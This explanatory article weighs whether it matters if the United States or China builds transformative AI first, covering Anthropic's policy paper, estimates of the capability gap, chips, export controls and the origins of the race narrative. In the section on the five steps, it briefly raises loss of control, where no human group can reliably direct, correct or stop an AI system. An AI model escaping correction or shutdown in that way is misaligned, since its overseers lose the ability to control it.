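# Whether it matters if the United States or China develops transformative AI first

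## The claim that the country of origin will decide the outcome

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the leading companies trying to build it are American, and China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories close behind. Many American officials and AI executives believe that whichever country develops it first will shape what follows, and that it should be the United States. Critics doubt that being first brings a lasting advantage, or that such an advantage would bring control over what the technology does. The disagreement already bears on policy, because US export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China partly to keep the United States ahead.

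*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, argues for the claim at length. Anthropic writes that a good transition to transformative AI "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules and norms for its use, and that those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves. It wants elected governments to set those rules, and it names the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

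Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic thinks powerful AI could remove that limit. It also expects armies to deploy new AI abilities within weeks, and it expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a country ahead in AI would get ahead in those fields too. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes most of the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, but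 he grants this point "some validity" because Chinese regulations might require a laboratory to report such vulnerabilities to the state, though it is unclear whom the regulations cover.

Anthropic claims only that the outcome depends "in part" on the country of origin. It describes competition on four fronts (the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition). It ranks capability highest, but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. It asks for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, measured by the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today, and estimates the present lead at "at least several months". It argues that a longer lead would relieve the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly, and would give Washington more leverage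 in talks with Beijing about safety. This claim about improved odds is harder to refute than the popular version, that "there is no second place" in this contest, which Sean Durns gives in the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*.

Durns was answering Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most of the world's leading models. In an interview that CNN (2025) broadcast on 13 July 2025, Fareed Zakaria compared AI to electricity, which Americans pioneered and the Soviet Union later used, and asked what difference it makes who gets there first. "I think in the final analysis, I don't think it does," Huang replied. He said a company choosing a model to help its sales staff could use either a Chinese or an American one. He immediately added that wanting to be the world's best is "core to the American spirit".

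The remark is narrower than it sounds when read with the rest of the interview. Huang also said that he wanted American technology to become a global standard, as the dollar is, and that this required selling it to developers everywhere, including those in China. His later statements put more emphasis on American leadership. In May 2026 he said in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* that the United States must lead in "every layer" of the industry, from energy and chips upward. In prepared remarks to a closed congressional interview on 1 December 2026, he warned against ceding leadership in AI infrastructure to China, according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* quotes him as saying that America should always have the most advanced chips first. So Huang does think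 national position matters, but he judges it mainly by whose hardware and software the world builds on, and gives much less weight to which country trains the first model of a given ability.

Both speakers had money at stake. Six weeks before the CNN broadcast, Nvidia (2025) had reported a $4.5 billion charge after Washington began to require licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. That August, Huang described the Chinese market as a $50 billion opportunity, according to Fortune (2025). The business has since shrunk. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reported $2.4 billion of licensed data center sales to China in a quarter when Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, after which the company stopped those shipments. Huang no longer runs Nvidia, which announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. He still had a reason to defend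 the company's record in December, because lawmakers asked him about alleged smuggling of its chips (NPR, *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the law.

Anthropic asks for policies that would hold back its competitors, including tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It also wants government help in exporting American AI. Other American companies also invoke a race with China, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, to ask for new energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulation and access to copyrighted data. But simple self-interest does not account for everything Anthropic has done. In September 2025 it cut off customers more than 50 percent owned by companies in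 unsupported countries such as China. One of its executives said this would cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time, so it could afford the loss, and the rule also kept its models from possible rivals, but the company still gave up sales it could have kept.

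### What would count as first

People often use two other terms in place of transformative AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, although since September 2026 US officials have also used the word for AI in general. AGI and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. The capability and the effect could arrive years apart.

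Even AGI has no agreed threshold. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one. Other definitions are based on economic results rather than abilities, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent. METR uses the term for AI that can automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

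A laboratory could meet one of these tests years before it meets another, and different countries could meet different tests first. An American company might have the best system for writing software while a Chinese company has the best system for running robots, a field to which Beijing gives high priority. One country could also build the first AGI while another is sooner to use AGI across its economy. Mythos Preview suggests that AI could gain abilities that matter to an army or an intelligence service before it meets any of these tests.

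Anthropic accepts part of this. It says that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue instead that a race needs a defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race in gross domestic product. The only goal they can find for an AGI race is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all rivals. If they are right, there is much less reason for alarm at coming second when there is no finish line, because the loser can catch up. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observe that the most common account of AGI includes the crucial strategic advantage it would give the country that reaches it first. That account makes the claim true by definition, without showing whether a system with those abilities would in fact confer the advantage.

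### What "built here" can mean

Location is no clearer, since it can refer to a company's headquarters and staff, the data centers where it trains its models, the origin of its chips, its owners, or the government whose laws bind it. These are often all in the same country, but in some of the most important cases they are not. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Those models are Chinese if judged by headquarters, but the data centers are in other countries and the chips come from an American-led supply chain.

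American export law did not cover this arrangement because it applied to the sale of chips, not their remote use. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced rules to prevent such remote access, NPR reported. The change makes the nationality of a data center's users matter, as well as the center's location.

The chips also depend on companies outside the United States. Anthropic credits the lead in compute (the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models) to firms in several democracies, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, as well as Nvidia and other American companies. The American advantage in compute therefore belongs partly to an alliance and depends on that alliance holding. Finished products mix origins as well, and Ding considers an all-American or all-Chinese AI system "fanciful at best". He points out that Perplexity,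 an American company, has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Perplexity also supported a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that was further trained to remove censorship.

Anthropic's rules for customers give the clearest statement of why ownership and law matter. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies subject to control from countries like China may face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, "regardless of where they operate". By that standard, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

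Chips and data centers help determine who can train the best model, while ownership and jurisdiction determine who can give orders to the people who trained it. Anthropic's case that the United States can extend its lead is mostly about chips, but its case that the lead matters is mostly about jurisdiction, so evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

### The five steps

To get from "built here" to "a good outcome for us", five things have to hold:

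1. The country leads: its laboratories have the most capable models.
2. The lead lasts or grows, so that the country has time to use it before others catch up.
3. The lead becomes economic and military power.
4. The builders control the system, which does what they intend and which they can correct or stop.
5. The country's institutions control the builders, and would use the power differently from the rival's institutions.

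Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, reconstruct the case for it differently, using four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing too or is likely to. The second assumption combines steps 2 and 3 and assumes step 4. The first and last concern whether a country should race, which is a separate question from whether the winner's nationality matters.

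They also distinguish two meanings of "us". In the national-interest version, Americans should fear a dominant China just because it would be a rival with power over them. The moral version makes the larger claim that an American lead would be better for the world, and it depends on all of step 5, including the part about using power differently. Anthropic argues for the moral version when it says authoritarian leadership would be worse for those regimes' own citizens "or anyone else".

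Anthropic defends step 2 by arguing that compute makes experiments possible, that experiments yield better algorithms, and that this cycle will speed up as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Ding disputes steps 3 and 5. He expects AI to spread slowly through economies and armies, and he doubts that China would entrench repression around the world if it matched the United States in AI. One reader commented on his essay that he had been too dismissive of very rapid improvement driven by AI research on AI. This objection is important because Ding himself allows that such improvement could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies did.

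A chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose the United States leads and each of the four later steps independently has a 0.7 probability of holding. The probability that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If the probability of each step is 0.9, the result is about 0.66, and if it is 0.5, the result is about 0.06.

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured the probabilities, and the steps are not independent. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress from AI systems doing AI research, would make a lasting lead and military superiority more likely, but it could make control less likely by leaving developers little time to test each new system. If each step has a probability of 0.7, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from zero, if at least one step always fails, to 0.7, if the steps always succeed or fail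 together.

The calculation also treats each step as all or nothing, but a partial advantage can matter. A government with sole use of a model like Mythos Preview for a few months could repair its own systems or break into a rival's, even if the rival caught up soon afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advances in AI would bring substantial benefits in international competition even without a decisive advantage. Some failures would also be worse than others. Failure at step 2 would leave two countries with similar technology, while a bad enough failure at step 4 would lead to loss of control, where no human group can reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The nationality of the system's builders may then make little difference.

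## Where the most capable AI is built, and why

The first of the five steps is that one country's laboratories have the most capable models. This step is the easiest to check, and so far that country has been the United States. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In data from 2023 through 2025, American developers made every model that held the top score.

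Most of those developers are in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are within an hour's drive to the south. Epoch AI also lists the record holders since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The list begins with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Google DeepMind, the division that makes Gemini, has its head office in London, and Epoch assigns its models to both the United States and the United Kingdom.

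By July 2026 the US lead depended mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compared laboratories on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic were on almost the same path, and Google was already behind the best Chinese models. A lead that depends mainly on two companies in one city is a weak basis for predicting which country will develop transformative AI first, since that may still be years away.

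Much of the physical work happens outside California. OpenAI's first Stargate data center is in Abilene, Texas, xAI's Colossus is in Memphis, Tennessee, and Amazon built a large complex for Anthropic in Indiana. Nvidia, another Californian company, designs many of the chips in these data centers, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A Californian company may well train the first transformative system, but it would probably do so in another state and on chips made in Taiwan.

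### The gap with Chinese models

Epoch measures the American lead in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and works out how long ago the best American model was at the same level, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

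When the data ended, China was about eight months behind, which was more than the average gap. No Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Comparing scores leads to a similar estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models in Epoch's table, scored 145.3, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes about seven and a half months to gain 8.7 points.

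The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, reached nearly the same figure by a different route. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

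p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

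DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of about two months. Most of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's testing, DeepSeek scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, the scores were 44 and 78 percent, and on a set of difficult hacking problems they were 32 and 71 percent. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek scored poorly. But outsiders cannot check PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces export controls against China.

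Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report found that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That percentage is a difference in scores and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. When strong models all score near the top of a scale, gaining a few percentage points can take a long time.

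Graylin gives the lowest general estimate in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He writes that the gap has narrowed from 12 to 14 months to "roughly two to three months" but gives no method. He also reports that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. The Chinese models are popular partly because, by his account, they cost about a tenth as much.

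On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It planned to make the model open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model upset the belief in Washington that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

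That month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, estimated more cautiously that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to 10 months in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The estimate covers only cyber tasks and two open-weight models.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
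|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best released models on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford's index, in Business Today | March 2026 | Scores of the top models | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Not stated | 2 to 3 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | July 2026 | Two open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
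| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, unofficial ECI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The last two rows of the table cover the same model in the same month, but one gap is more than three times the other. According to scaling01, AI agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI gives more weight to success on hard benchmarks. Epoch had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from available results, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2.

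Results on individual tests vary even more. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first for building web pages that people liked, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved about 39 percent of the hardest research-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

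A lead in AI has its clearest military use in cyber operations, and there the gap between the best American models and Kimi K3 was wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, so it could already threaten small, badly defended networks. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, and the public versions of the American models give less help.

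All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but the best model may be one that its developer has not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April. In June the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller version of the same model. For more than three months, comparisons of public models left out the strongest American model. Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private. If so, future estimates of the gap will be less reliable, because both countries' best models may be missing from them.

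Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so, as Epoch AI notes, the gap between the countries looks much like the gap between open and closed models. In a newer analysis, Epoch finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. This is a useful hint about how far China is behind, but a laboratory's reasons for publishing its weights may have little to do with its nationality.

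The same analysis shows that the size of a lead in months depends on how it is measured. The average gap was eight points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year, yet Epoch counts a gap of four months. This is probably because the frontier advances in jumps. Just after a big release, the follower is many points behind, but the gap in months is small because the leading model is only a few weeks old. For the same reason, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The second measure is the one that matters for a country hoping to use its lead. For Kimi K3 the first measure was about five months, while on past trends Chinese models would need about 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it.

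The best-supported estimate of the US lead over China in general AI ability in mid-2026 is four to eight months. It comes from public methods that give weight to hard problems. The lead was much smaller in everyday programming and probably larger than average in advanced hacking. These comparisons all predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Before their release, scaling01 predicted that the two models would end talk of China having caught up.

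### Chips, capital, talent and electricity

The American advantage is greatest in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

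Neither figure gives the current ratio between the two countries. The 4 percent comes from comparing planned production at two companies, and it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. The 11-to-1 ratio is what would follow a change in policy, so the ratio before the change was presumably smaller. Anthropic also wants the tighter controls that these numbers support.

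China's main difficulty is manufacturing chips. It cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, and it cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. Graylin, who opposes most of the export controls, agrees that China's chip industry is one to two generations behind the best Western products.

More compute does not guarantee a proportionate lead in models. In Epoch's table, the estimated training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. So xAI used roughly 120 times as much compute, but its model scored only 2.4 points higher on the ECI, the equivalent of about two months of progress. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, and Moonshot had four more months to learn from other laboratories' work. Even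 so, a difference that large suggests a follower can come close with far less compute than the leader. But if better methods come from experiments that also need chips, as Anthropic argues, a chip shortage would harm a laboratory that was trying to lead more than one that was following.

The United States is also far ahead in private investment. Stanford's index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counts 50 American models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global (2026). Private investment alone understates China's effort, because Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars of state money into AI and semiconductors. But Graylin himself describes Chinese spending on AI infrastructure as a fraction of the American total. American laboratories also earn more from customers, and that revenue pays for the next generation of chips.

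The United States and China are much closer in talent. Graylin writes that people born and educated in China make up about half of the world's AI researchers and that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of AI papers. Caixin Global reports that China accounts for 41 percent of the top publications in Stanford's index. Anthropic, which has little reason to praise its Chinese competitors, calls their talent world-class. Many of the researchers born and educated in China now work for American companies, however, which makes American laboratories dependent on immigration. If Washington admitted fewer foreign researchers, or if many of them went home, that would help Chinese laboratories.

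China has the advantage in electricity. It adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to Graylin, and Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths. Cheap power can partly make up for inferior chips, because a company can run more of them and accept higher energy use per calculation, but only if it can obtain enough chips. Chips currently limit China, so its surplus electricity would matter most if it learned to produce good chips in large numbers, or if American companies ran short of power for theirs.

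### What export controls do to the gap

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, the input it finds hardest to replace. A shortage of the best chips makes large training runs and experiments more expensive or impossible, and without foreign equipment China struggles to manufacture its own. These effects are not immediate, because Chinese companies can keep using chips they already own, and a laboratory may take a year or more to turn additional chips into a better model.

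US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The government began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20 that spring, and later allowed sales to China of the more powerful H200. Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China by spring 2026, according to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Graylin cites, partly because Beijing required Chinese buyers to seek approval. The licensed sales that Mathur reported came later, and Nvidia has since stopped them.

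Chinese companies also obtained American chips in other ways. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in foreign data centers. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict this, but the Senate had not acted by May.

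The administration then restricted remote access to American AI chips abroad by regulation on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the rule. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the center will provide computing power above a set limit to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of chip speed, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that they will be diverted to China.

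If Washington enforces that limit, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips at one site to train a model of the kind Moonshot made in 2025, but not one at the frontier. By a rough calculation using Epoch's estimates of training compute, 750 H100s would need about five months to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to train one like GPT-5. This assumes each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40 percent of its maximum.

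The rule's weak point is enforcement, because it exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, and the chips in those systems can also train language models. Inspectors would have to find out what customers do with the chips. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. His department had resisted the restrictions for some time, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio supported stronger controls, according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the rule the "first good-faith effort" to close loopholes in a year and a half.

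Diplomacy could also weaken it. The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. A government that uses controls as leverage in negotiations may trade them away. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders were friendly in public but left their disagreement over chips unresolved.

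People disagree about whether the controls work at all. Graylin points out that the gap shrank while Washington tightened them. He argues that they pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and develop domestic replacements, and that Washington will lose its leverage as China comes to need the United States less. Some new Chinese models already run on Chinese chips, at Beijing's urging. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its main programs for chip independence years before the controls and has still not caught up. It also says that executives at Chinese laboratories call the shortage of compute a chief constraint on their work.

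The gap might have closed faster without the controls, so the timing Graylin describes does not show that they failed. Anthropic's position is also hard to test, because Anthropic credits the controls when China is behind and blames loopholes and distillation when China is close. The November rule should provide better evidence. If rented chips have been as important as Anthropic believes and Washington enforces the limit, Chinese progress should slow noticeably in 2027 or 2028.

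The two sides disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Graylin accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment have held Chinese companies back in the near term, but he mainly warns about the longer run. A policy can slow China for five years and make it more independent in 15. Who is first therefore depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, China will have had little time to replace American chips, and the controls will probably have favored the United States. If it takes until the 2040s, the industry China built in response may matter more than the early delay.

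### Forecasts of which country will be first

There are few direct forecasts, and most extend trends in test scores. When scaling01 projected the Artificial Analysis index forward, Chinese models passed American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot passed Anthropic as early as February 2027. Using the ECI, the same analyst found no date at which China would catch up. The choice of index therefore changes which country is predicted to lead, as well as the size of the gap in July 2026. The ECI is the better guide to general ability for the reasons already given, but scaling01's ECI forecast depends on a provisional score for Kimi K3 and an estimated one for Mythos Preview.

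State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the field, tracks a prediction that China will take the lead in frontier AI. By July 2026 Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but none had taken and held first place. State of AI would also count it in China's favor if an open-weight Chinese model became the usual choice of developers abroad, though that would be better evidence of the model's price and availability than of who has the most capable system.

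None of these forecasts is about transformative AI itself. They assume that whoever leads on today's tests will also be first to build a much more powerful system, and that chips, money and methods will keep improving at recent rates. On those assumptions, an American company is more likely to be first, probably one in California, where the leading laboratories are. But a lead of four to eight months is small compared with the uncertainty about when such a system will arrive, and a single new method discovered in Beijing or Hangzhou could reverse that lead.

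## Whether China is trying to be first

Forecasts that extend trends in test scores leave out what each country is trying to do. Two countries are in a race only if they have the same goal, and talk of an AI race with China usually mixes two goals. One is to have an AI industry as strong as any other country's. China has openly pursued this since 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The other is to build AGI or superintelligence before anyone else, to gain lasting power over rivals. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has organized itself to build it first.

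### How the idea took hold in Washington

The 2017 plan alarmed American defense and technology circles, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

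In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, traces part of the reasoning to AI safety researchers. They had realized that governments could restrict dangerous AI by restricting the chips it needs. He writes that in 2021 and 2022 they worried about misuse by anyone, and that the worry then narrowed to China. According to Transformer, the belief spread among officials after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first.

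Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these beliefs in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay of June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could advance from roughly human level to far above it in that time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), which collects such statements, calls this view the dominance doctrine. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "mobilizes in the race to AGI", but did not claim that it was already racing.

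That condition mattered less as the idea spread. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Both parties used the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden insisting in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, making similar remarks four months later.

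The Trump administration kept the word "race" but often used it to mean a contest over whose technology the world uses, rather than over who develops transformative AI first. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Sacks's definition gives the administration a reason to sell chips abroad, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes exports of American chips, data storage and models as its new priority.

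By September 2026 senior US officials sounded more like Aschenbrenner again. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*. Neither explained in these remarks what winning would mean. China competes for customers and technical standards, and evidence of that competition can easily be mistaken for evidence of a race to AGI.

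### What companies contributed

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies promoted the idea. It traces the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, and compares it with what the companies were asking for at the time. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which is largely based on the paper.

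Some of their examples are damaging. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal.

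*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries and linked American values to lightly regulated AI, and several senators then took up the argument. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen says that officials who favor regulation start talking about beating the Chinese once he mentions China.

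This research shows that companies used the race argument and benefited when officials accepted it, but it is weaker evidence of how much the companies changed policy. Scale AI's chief executive warned a House subcommittee about Chinese spending, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, but the Pentagon might have bought the same services without the warning. The Transformer article also collects cases where companies mentioned China but doesn't count how often they relied on other arguments. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", give more weight to officials and policy commentators, who see AI as important to national security because it has both military and civilian uses.

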